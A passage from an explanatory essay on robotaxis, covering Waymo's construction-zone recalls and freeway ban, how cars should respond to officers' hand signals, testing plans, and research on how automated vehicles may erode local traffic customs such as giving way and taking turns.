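In other incidents, nobody was directing traffic. The Washington Times (2026) reports that Waymo cars in the Phoenix area drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones six times in April 2026, and that seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between lane closure cones on 18 May. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives two possible causes. The software might fail to recognise the construction zone, or it might put too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards. Waymo began updating the software on 16 June, according to *Software may allow vehicle to enter and drive in freeway construction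 zones* (2026). But Rivers counts eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and three on 9 November.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles then barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. A DMV spokesperson said the cars "pose an imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering active construction zones. On 18 November, Waymo suspended freeway trips across the country. It is still working on a permanent remedy for the closed-lane recall, which covers the same 4,488 vehicles as the hand-signal recall.

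The ban is therefore based mainly on how the cars handled cones and closed lanes, and is poor evidence of how well they follow an officer's hand signals. The two problems also need different remedies. A row of cones usually stays in place for hours, so the first car to find it, or the road agency, can warn the whole fleet. An officer's signal may change every few seconds, and only a car at the junction can read it in time.

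### Waymo's crash record

Waymo points out that none of the closed-lane incidents caused a collision or an injury. It also maintains that its cars are much safer than human drivers. In December 2025 the company said its cars had injury crashes involving pedestrians at a twelfth of the human rate, according to Bloomberg's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025). Rivers cites a more recent company figure of 95% fewer serious crashes.

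If those figures are roughly right, taking the cars off the road altogether would probably lead to more injuries. But the figures reveal little about how the cars behave around people directing traffic, because such encounters are rare. If one trip in 2,000 passed an officer directing traffic, and the car made a mistake in 2% of those encounters, only one trip in 100,000 would go wrong, which would hardly show in an overall crash rate. Waymo plans to expand from about 4,000 cars to 20,000 in 14 months, according to Maxwell. At 20 trips per car per day, the larger fleet would make four such mistakes every day, some of them at crash scenes with firefighters on the road.

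### Commands a car should question

Hogan asks what a robotaxi should do if the person waving it through a red light isn't a police officer. The answer depends on how sure the car is of the person's authority, and on which mistake is worse. Let a needless wait cost 1. Let driving through a red light for someone without authority, or ignoring a real officer's "stop", cost 20 on average, since there won't always be traffic in the way. If *p* is the probability that the person has authority, the car should go through the red light only if:

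20 × (1 − *p*) < 1 × *p*

This requires *p* to be above about 95%. Under the same assumptions, it is better to obey a "stop" at a green light whenever *p* is above about 5%. So the car should stop for almost anyone who seems to be directing traffic, but pass a red light only for someone it has firmly identified.

When a power cut turns off the traffic lights, bystanders sometimes step in to direct traffic. Because there is no red light to override, the car can approach the junction as it would any other without signals, and use the bystander's gestures as evidence of what other drivers will do.

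A car that stops for almost anyone directing traffic is easy to fool, since high-visibility jackets are cheap. Someone wearing one could stop a robotaxi with a passenger inside, but they could also do that by standing in front of it, so ignoring false "stop" signals would gain little. A false diversion is more worrying because it could send the passenger down a deserted side street. Before leaving its route, the car should look for a second sign that the diversion is real, such as a patrol car, a line of cones or other drivers turning the same way, or ask a remote adviser to check.

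Two officers may seem to give conflicting commands. Often one of the signals is meant for another lane, so the car should first check who each signal is for. If the conflict remains, stopping is usually safer, except when an officer is trying to move the car out of a fire engine's way. In that case, the car should follow the officer who is closest and clearly facing it. If the same officer gives two conflicting commands, the later one replaces the earlier one.

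In the last of Hogan's cases, an officer diverts a robotaxi onto a highway where it isn't allowed to drive. An officer can set aside many ordinary rules, so a car should cross a solid line or use the wrong side of the road when told to. But the highway ban exists because regulators doubt that the software can drive there safely, and an officer's order doesn't make it any safer. The car should pull over before the ramp, where others can get past, and connect the officer to a remote staff member. This will annoy an officer who is trying to clear a road, so companies should agree with the police beforehand on how to handle such cases. PERF, an American police research organisation, describes an earlier workshop on driverless cars where participants called for standard protocols of this kind.

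### What the law requires

Laws requiring drivers to obey people who direct traffic predate driverless cars. California's Vehicle Code makes it an offence to wilfully refuse to obey a uniformed officer's lawful signal or direction. In Britain, the Highway Code requires drivers to obey signals from police officers and traffic wardens, and school crossing patrols' signs. Such laws were written for drivers whom an officer can stop and fine. *New Calif. Law Gives Police a Way to Cite Autonomous Vehicles* describes the resulting enforcement gap, which California set out to close with Assembly Bill 1777.

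Since 1 July 2026, California police have been able to issue a notice of noncompliance to the manufacturer when a driverless car breaks traffic law, including when it enters an active emergency scene. Maxwell reports that the manufacturer must send each notice to the Department of Motor Vehicles within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer asks for a priority review. The manufacturer must run an emergency line that connects police and firefighters to a remote operator within 30 seconds. During an emergency, officials can order the manufacturer to clear its cars from an area within two minutes.

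The emergency line is useful for moving a stuck car, but it can't replace a hand signal, because a car at 50 km/h travels more than 400 metres in 30 seconds. The officers on Interstate 280 had no contact with Waymo before or after the traffic break, according to Potter, and they blocked the robotaxi with their own cars.

### Testing before release

A test has to continue after the car has stopped. In the memory example, 5% of "stop" commands last longer than a minute, so some trials should run well over a minute. Testers should set the traffic light to green while the officer is out of view, because a car without memory might stay stopped for a red light and pass the test by luck.

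| What to test | What testers vary | What counts as a failure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Authority | Officer, road worker, crossing guard, firefighter, cyclist in a high-visibility jacket | Ignoring someone with authority, or passing a red light for someone without it |
| Addressee | Signal meant for this lane or the next one | Acting on the other lane's signal |
| Memory | Officer out of view for 1 to 60 seconds | Moving off without a release |
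| Competing goals | A bus or ambulance waits behind the stopped car | Moving off without a release |
| Release | Officer beckons, hands over to a colleague or leaves | Waiting more than five seconds once the way is clear |

Moving off without a release is the most dangerous of these failures. Testing for it with four kinds of authorised person and five lengths of time out of view gives 20 conditions. By the 3/*n* rule, showing that the failure rate is below 1% takes about 300 error-free trials in each condition, or about 6,000 in total. Developers can run most of these trials in simulation and repeat the worst cases on a test track, where working officers should give the signals in their own way.

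Developers should repeat the whole set before every release, including releases that don't touch gesture recognition. After the August 2025 update changed how Waymo's cars predicted other road users, the cars began to drive past school buses.

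## How machine behaviour changes local norms

The law requires drivers to obey a police officer's raised palm, but not to take turns at a narrow stretch of road, wave a neighbour on or raise a hand in thanks. These customs last only while people expect others to reciprocate. Norm erosion happens when people stop following a local norm, or stop expecting others to follow it.

A rough calculation shows how machines could start this. Suppose giving way delays one driver by three seconds and saves the other six. The drivers are neighbours who meet often and remember their last encounter. A driver who gave way then has a 70% chance of being let through next time, while one who pushed in has a 10% chance. Giving way therefore saves a driver an average of (0.7 − 0.1) × 6 = 3.6 seconds at the next encounter, slightly more than the three seconds lost.

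If robotaxis that give way to everyone replace some of the neighbours' cars, a driver saves no time later by giving way to a robotaxi, because it will give way next time regardless. If drivers treat all cars alike, the average time they later save for each time they give way drops below three seconds once robotaxis make up more than a sixth of the traffic. Robotaxis that never gave way would have the same effect, since the driver's behaviour would again not affect theirs.

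Drivers can often recognise a robotaxi, so they may treat it differently and still take turns with one another. Most people on a city street also never meet again, and give way out of habit or kindness. A custom like this erodes only if people carry habits they pick up around machines into their dealings with each other. Most of the available evidence covers only how people treat the machines.

### Stepping out because the car will stop

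The best-known prediction comes from Millard-Ball's *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), which treats crossing the road as the game of chicken described earlier. Pedestrians today usually yield to cars even when they have the right of way, because they have far more to lose and the driver might be drunk or distracted. A self-driving car is never drunk or distracted and it follows the law, so people can cross in front of it whenever they like, provided it has enough room to brake. Millard-Ball imagines a 2050 in which traffic barely moves in city centres and children play basketball in residential streets.

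Local norms shape what drivers and pedestrians expect of each other. Scientific American's *How Pedestrians Will Defeat Autonomous Vehicles* explains that where pedestrians usually wait, drivers don't expect anyone to step out, which makes stepping out riskier and gives pedestrians more reason to wait. Cars that always stop would break this cycle in the same way in every city.

How fast that happens depends on whether people can tell which cars are driverless. With the losses used earlier, 1 for waiting and 100 for being hit, a pedestrian does better to step out than to wait if the chance of being hit is below 1%. Suppose human drivers would hit 5% of those who step out in front of them, and robotaxis none. If people can't tell the cars apart, they do better to step out only once robotaxis make up more than 80% of traffic, but if they can, they do better to step out in front of any robotaxi,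 even the first. The turquoise lights that California and Nevada have approved for Mercedes-Benz cars would make driverless cars easier to recognise.

A survey of 493 people in Australia, summarised in *Wait or cross?* (2026), gives the prediction some support. Respondents said they were more willing to make a risky crossing in front of an automated vehicle than in front of a human driver. However, Motamedi and colleagues cite observations of real crossings that found no discernible difference between the two.

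The most detailed field evidence is from London. *Pedestrians’ perceived vulnerability and observed behaviours relating to crossing and passing interactions* (Hulse, 2023) reports how people behaved around four driverless pods on a Greenwich path that only pedestrians and cyclists had used before. Of 66 people who reached an unmarked crossing point as a pod approached, 89% didn't wait for it to pass, compared with 60% to 65% in earlier studies of ordinary traffic. About half of the 66 crossed in front of the pod, and another 41% set off but went round behind it.

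People were much more likely to give way to a pod travelling along the path. When it came towards them, 95% moved aside, and when it came from behind, 73% did. Before the trial, 267 local people had rated pedestrians as no safer around automated vehicles than around ordinary ones. Hulse concludes that the evidence did not support Millard-Ball's prediction.

That conclusion seems a little too strong, because the crossing figures look consistent with the boldness he predicted. But the pods travelled at only 9 mph, and the earlier studies involved cars on roads. Without a human-driven pod for comparison, we can't tell whether people were bold because nobody was driving or because the pod was slow. Hulse also warns that people may become bolder with experience, and these observations lasted only five weeks.

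Some people test a machine's limits. In *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, the pedestrians involved in the three emergency stops said they had been deliberately testing the person who could stop the vehicle, and would have been less aggressive without that safeguard. In one of the 264 encounters in Greenwich, a man deliberately stayed in front of a pod and made it crawl along behind him, then made an aggressive remark and gesture at it and let it pass. In another, a man pressed his face to a pod's window, which forced it to stop.

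People have also obstructed robotaxis in more serious ways. In 2023, activists in San Francisco disabled driverless cars by placing traffic cones on their bonnets. In 2024, men in the same city stood in front of a Waymo car and harassed the woman inside. Like Millard-Ball's pedestrians, these people relied on the car not to push through, but they weren't trying to cross the road sooner. Such incidents are a reason to protect passengers, but they are weak evidence that ordinary pedestrians are abandoning the custom of waiting.

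Drivers may exploit automated vehicles too. *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (2026) cites a field experiment in which drivers accepted smaller gaps and followed more closely around an automated vehicle, which the experimenters attributed to its defensive driving. *Automated Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections* (2024) describes a less settled body of research. Some researchers argue that drivers respond to how much they trust the technology, regardless of how the vehicle drives. In one study, only aggressive and moderate drivers became more aggressive. Recordings from real traffic fairly consistently show people following automated vehicles more closely, but critics have proposed other explanations. For example, a robotaxi that changes speed smoothly may be easier to follow.

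This evidence makes it plausible that some people take advantage of cautious machines, but none of these studies shows that the same people then step out in front of human drivers, or cut them off, more often than before.

### When steering assistance removes the need to take turns

The strongest evidence that automation can change how people treat one another comes from a laboratory experiment. In *Emergence and collapse of reciprocity in semiautomatic driving coordination experiments with humans* (Shirado, Kasahara and Christakis, 2023), 300 people drove small robot cars over the internet. Each pair drove towards each other on a single-lane road for ten rounds. Either driver could leave the road to let the other through, but doing so cut that driver's speed by 75%. Drivers could earn up to $1.50 per round, and the amount fell with every second they took. Anyone who crashed or took longer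 than 30 seconds earned nothing.

In the main experiment, some pairs drove without assistance. Others had cars that automatically braked once near an obstacle, swerved off the road at the last moment, or did both. Half the pairs could also send two messages, "Go ahead." and "Thank you!" The table shows the share of rounds in which drivers gave way as part of taking turns.

| Assistance | Without messages | With messages |
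| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 5.3% | 24.7% |
| Automatic braking | 7.3% | 32.0% |
| Automatic steering | 0% | 0% |
| Both | 5.3% | 5.3% |

Automatic steering eliminated turn-taking, but automatic braking did not reduce it. Among pairs without messages, braking assistance raised the share of rounds in which one driver gave way to the other from 34.6% to 48.6%, probably because it gave people more time to work out what the other driver would do and still left the decision to them.

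Steering assistance changed the drivers' incentives. If a clear run earns 10 points and leaving the road loses 4, two drivers who take turns giving way average 8. Without assistance, a driver who refuses to give way risks crashing and earning nothing, so both have a reason to give way sometimes. With automatic steering, a driver who refuses earns 10 if the other gives way and at least 6 if not. A driver who gives way earns 6 in either case, so neither has a reason any longer to be the first to do so.

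Drivers with automatic steering also messaged each other less. They sent at least one message 15.3% of the time, compared with 42.3% for drivers without assistance. They were approaching each other so fast that many of these messages arrived too late.

If a custom exists to prevent crashes and a machine prevents them better, people may be right to drop it. With messages available, drivers with automatic steering earned $0.65 a round, compared with $0.56 for drivers without assistance, and they earned more than even the pairs who managed to take turns. But two findings count against dropping the custom of taking turns. Participants were more satisfied with partners who gave way to them, and earning more did not make them any happier with their partners. And in cars with both kinds of assistance, refusing to give way took more time than giving way, so pairs would have done better by taking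 turns, but they still rarely did.

In a further test, 15 pairs drove five rounds with automatic steering and then five without. They did not give way significantly more often once the assistance was off, which Shirado and colleagues take as a sign that the damage persists. But these pairs had never taken turns, and five rounds gave them little time to start. Fifteen pairs is also a small sample for showing that nothing changed. People who have been letting each other out of side roads for 20 years may recover the habit sooner.

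Automatic steering seems to reduce turn-taking between drivers, whether the cars are physical or virtual. In *Realism Drives Interpersonal Reciprocity but Yields to AI-Assisted Egocentrism*, Shirado, Shimizu and colleagues (2025) tested 120 pairs of drivers. Pairs who could exchange messages but had no driving assistance took turns in 24.7% of rounds with physical cars and 17.3% with virtual ones. With automatic steering, nobody took turns in any version. The share of purely self-interested driving rose from 19.4% to 66.6%.

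Both experiments paired the same two people for ten rounds, which is more like driving in a small village than in a city. They also studied people whose own cars assist them, and no participant encountered a robotaxi. The results are therefore a more direct warning to makers of driver assistance than to robotaxi companies. An assistance system that slows the car but lets the driver settle who goes first may do less harm to local customs than one that decides for the driver.

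### Courtesies that nobody returns

People often thank each other after one of them gives way. In *Stopping Aside*, Mlynář, Eden and Evéquoz (2023) studied this in eight hours of video from the driverless shuttles in Sion, Switzerland. One street is 2.40 metres wide and the shuttle 2.11 metres, leaving about 15 centimetres on each side. In one clip, a man about to enter this street notices the shuttle, steps back behind the corner and turns to face its path. As the shuttle comes out, the attendant on board nods at him, and he walks on. In another, wider street, a family of six lines up along a wall within seconds, and the attendant raises a hand to them.

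In both clips the shuttle was driving itself, but a person on board thanked people. Mlynář and colleagues ask who will thank them when nobody is on board. The concern is that people who go unthanked often enough will stop being considerate, first towards machines and then towards each other.

Their study can't show whether this happens. They found 35 cases of people stopping to one side and analysed 18, which they chose partly because the attendant had acknowledged the pedestrian. The analysis therefore doesn't show how often people were thanked or how they behaved when they weren't. People also have good reason to stop to one side in a street that narrow, whether or not anyone thanks them. Pedestrians in Seoul were still making room for delivery robots after more than a year, though the robots rarely made room for them.

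People may also mistake a machine's automatic behaviour for courtesy. The shuttle in Sion stopped automatically whenever it detected an unexpected obstacle, and pedestrians routinely treated this as giving way. In one case, a man had just backed up against a wall to let the shuttle through when it stopped. The attendant nodded, and the man walked past. If people take automatic stops for favours, they may keep returning favours for longer than one would expect from how the shuttle works.

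A robotaxi could acknowledge people with a brief light or sound after they let it through. In the virtual-reality experiment, a car that replied to a raised hand was easier to predict, so an acknowledgement can be useful as well as polite. The car should give it only when somebody has changed course or waited. If it signalled to everyone it passed, people would soon ignore the signal.

### One driving style in many cities

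Human drivers pick up the customs of the place where they drive, but a robotaxi company can install the same software in every city overnight. Its cars would then be familiar to travellers, who often struggle with local customs. Scientific American describes tourists in Rome who hesitate and then dash across a street that residents cross calmly. However, a driving style that suits one city may cause trouble in another.

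A passenger interviewed for *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxi* (2026) said that drivers in Wuhan won't necessarily yield, and that the robotaxi brakes hard whenever other cars change lanes or overtake because it follows the rules more strictly. Passengers also described it as easy to cut off. This mismatch mainly disadvantages the robotaxi and its passengers. These passengers' impressions don't show that Wuhan's drivers have changed how they treat each other.

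A uniform driving style could still weaken a local custom by making it less reliable. On a narrow street, for example, drivers might normally let three cars through from one end, then three from the other. A robotaxi that always waits for a completely clear road will miss its turn, and one that follows the third car through will take a turn from the other end. If such mistakes happen several times an hour, drivers can no longer count on the pattern and may go back to pushing in, even when there is no robotaxi in the queue.

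### Copying bad habits

Adapting to local customs has risks because some customs are dangerous. Many American drivers roll through stop signs when nobody seems to be around. Tesla built this into its driver-assistance software, which could take a car through an all-way stop at up to 5.6 mph if it detected no moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby. In early 2022, after discussions with the federal safety regulator, Tesla recalled nearly 54,000 cars and disabled the feature with a software update. The company knew of no crashes caused by the feature.

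Tesla's cars could roll through stop signs safely only if the software detected everyone at risk, including a child behind a parked van. A full stop gives the car another second or two to detect the child, and gives other people time to see that it is their turn. Software that rolls through stop signs also repeats the exception in thousands of cars, whereas a driver who does so breaks the rule once.

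Waymo's cars have moved in a similar direction, though not necessarily as far. In late 2025, The Wall Street Journal reported that they were driving more assertively, as the company had intended. A year earlier, the Washington Post columnist Geoffrey Fowler described Waymo cars repeatedly failing to stop for him at a marked crossing in San Francisco. The robotaxi that met the traffic break on Interstate 280 edged towards an opening near the patrol cars. An impatient human driver might do any of these things, but nobody has shown that they share a cause.

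Designers should distinguish between two kinds of "assertive" behaviour. A robotaxi that promptly takes its own turn at a four-way stop supports the local norm, because everyone else can then take theirs. The New York driving experiment is consistent with this, since formal priority was best maintained with the responsive car. A robotaxi that drives past someone waiting at a crossing takes that person's turn. Software trained on human driving could learn both behaviours from the same recordings, so developers have to check separately whether it takes other people's turns.

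### Which customs deserve keeping, and who decides

People who want machines to follow the law strictly have a good case. Anyone can look up the law, including a visitor or a parent teaching a child to cross the road. Legislators made it in public, and courts can enforce it. Customs often suit the people who are already confident in traffic. In the "Pittsburgh left", for example, which Shirado and colleagues mention as a local norm, oncoming drivers let the first car waiting to turn left go ahead of them when the light turns green. This keeps traffic moving on narrow streets, but the turning car may cross the path of a pedestrian who has also just got a green light and has never heard of the custom.

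People who want machines to follow local norms can answer that the law doesn't settle most encounters in shared spaces, such as who goes first at an unmarked kerb in Britain or how long to wait for someone who is waving. A car still has to act, and doing what local people expect is usually safest. Strict compliance with the law can also cause crashes when drivers behind expect something else, as may have happened to the cautious woman who was hit from behind three times.

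The two sides conflict less than they seem to. Under a sensible policy, cars would obey the law and follow local custom where the law leaves a choice. They could let others merge in turn, or pull in early on a narrow street, but couldn't roll through stop signs. The hard cases are customs that break the law but help people, such as the Pittsburgh left. A city could change the rule at junctions where the custom is safe, or add a short green arrow for turning traffic. Either would be better than a company quietly programming its cars to break the law.

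Companies have the best data on how encounters turn out, but they shouldn't make these decisions alone, because their passengers benefit from a faster trip while pedestrians bear much of the risk. It would be reasonable for a company to publish how its cars behave in common situations, such as how long they wait at a crossing, and for the city to approve or change that behaviour after hearing from residents. Those residents should include people who walk slowly or can't see a wave, because a custom that works well for most people may work badly for them.

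Some customs deserve to disappear, such as pedestrians' habit, noted by Millard-Ball, of giving up a right of way that the law grants them. Suppose human drivers stop for 40% of people waiting at a crossing and robotaxis stop for 95%. If a fifth of the cars are robotaxis, 51% of cars will stop, and the average number of cars that arrive until one stops will fall from 2.5 to about 2. A stopped robotaxi also makes the drivers behind it in the same lane yield. On a street with several lanes, though, a person used to robotaxis may walk past one that has stopped and into the path of a human driver who hasn't.

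Millard-Ball also sees a possible benefit in pedestrians gaining power over cars. Cities could make their centres more walkable and have cars drop people off at the edges. They could also restrict pedestrians with fences along the pavement and more fines for jaywalking. Scientific American describes a third outcome from his paper, in which people keep driving themselves because pedestrians still fear human drivers and get out of their way. Whether pedestrians and drivers keep negotiating at the kerb therefore depends partly on planners, who could end the practice more completely with fences than robotaxis would.

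### Monitoring a street before and after launch

None of the field studies above compares how people on a street treated one another before robotaxis arrived and a year or two later. They mostly compare automated and human-driven vehicles over the same period. Hulse recorded how 200 people used the Greenwich path without the pods. More than half kept to the middle or spread across it, whereas most people who met a pod moved to the open side. This shows how people responded to a passing pod, but not whether they became less considerate towards each other.

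Researchers can measure changes in local customs. Hulse cites a study from New Zealand in which researchers filmed a street before and after planners turned it into a shared space. Before the change, drivers had priority in 91% of encounters. In the two years after it, pedestrians had priority in 52% and then 53% of encounters. A city could use the same method for robotaxis, but it would have to start filming before the launch because it couldn't reconstruct the old customs afterwards.

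To tell whether robotaxis have changed a local norm, observers should concentrate on encounters that involve only people and human-driven cars. Pedestrians who step in front of robotaxis more boldly have learned something about robotaxis, but the local norm has changed if they start doing it to human drivers too.

| Custom | What to count among people | Sign of decline |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Letting someone cross | Drivers who slow for a person waiting at an unmarked kerb | Fewer slow down |
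| Waiting for a safe gap | People who step out and make a driver brake hard | More do so |
| Taking turns | Cars that merge one by one where two lanes become one | More cars push in behind the car ahead |
| Waving someone on | Offers that the other person accepts within two seconds | More people hesitate or ignore the offer |
| Giving thanks | People who nod or wave after someone lets them go | Fewer do so |

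Researchers need the same counts from similar streets without robotaxis, since customs also change with the season, the number of tourists and the state of the road. Suppose the share of drivers who let people cross falls from 40% to 33% on streets with robotaxis, and from 42% to 40% on the comparison streets. Subtracting the two-point fall on the comparison streets from the seven-point fall on the robotaxi streets gives a best estimate of the robotaxis' effect, a fall of five percentage points.

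Detecting a five-point effect takes about 3,000 encounters on each kind of street in each period, and detecting a ten-point effect takes about 750. These figures assume that the streets are otherwise alike. Because streets always differ somewhat, observers should spread the encounters over at least five streets of each kind. Thanks are rare across all encounters, so it is better to count them only after somebody has given way, when people have a reason to give them.

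Observers should film in the same months and at the same times of day, including rush hour, and return six months, one year and two years after the launch. They should record how many robotaxis pass each hour and the date of every software update. If robotaxis are weakening a custom, the custom should decline most where robotaxis are most common. An abrupt change just after an update would suggest that the software caused it.

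The city and the company should agree before the launch on how large a decline requires action. If a custom declines by more than that, the company can change how its cars behave on half of the affected streets and keep their behaviour the same on the rest. A recovery on only the changed streets would be good evidence that the cars had caused the decline. Observers should allow several months for a recovery, because people may take longer to resume a custom than they took to drop it.
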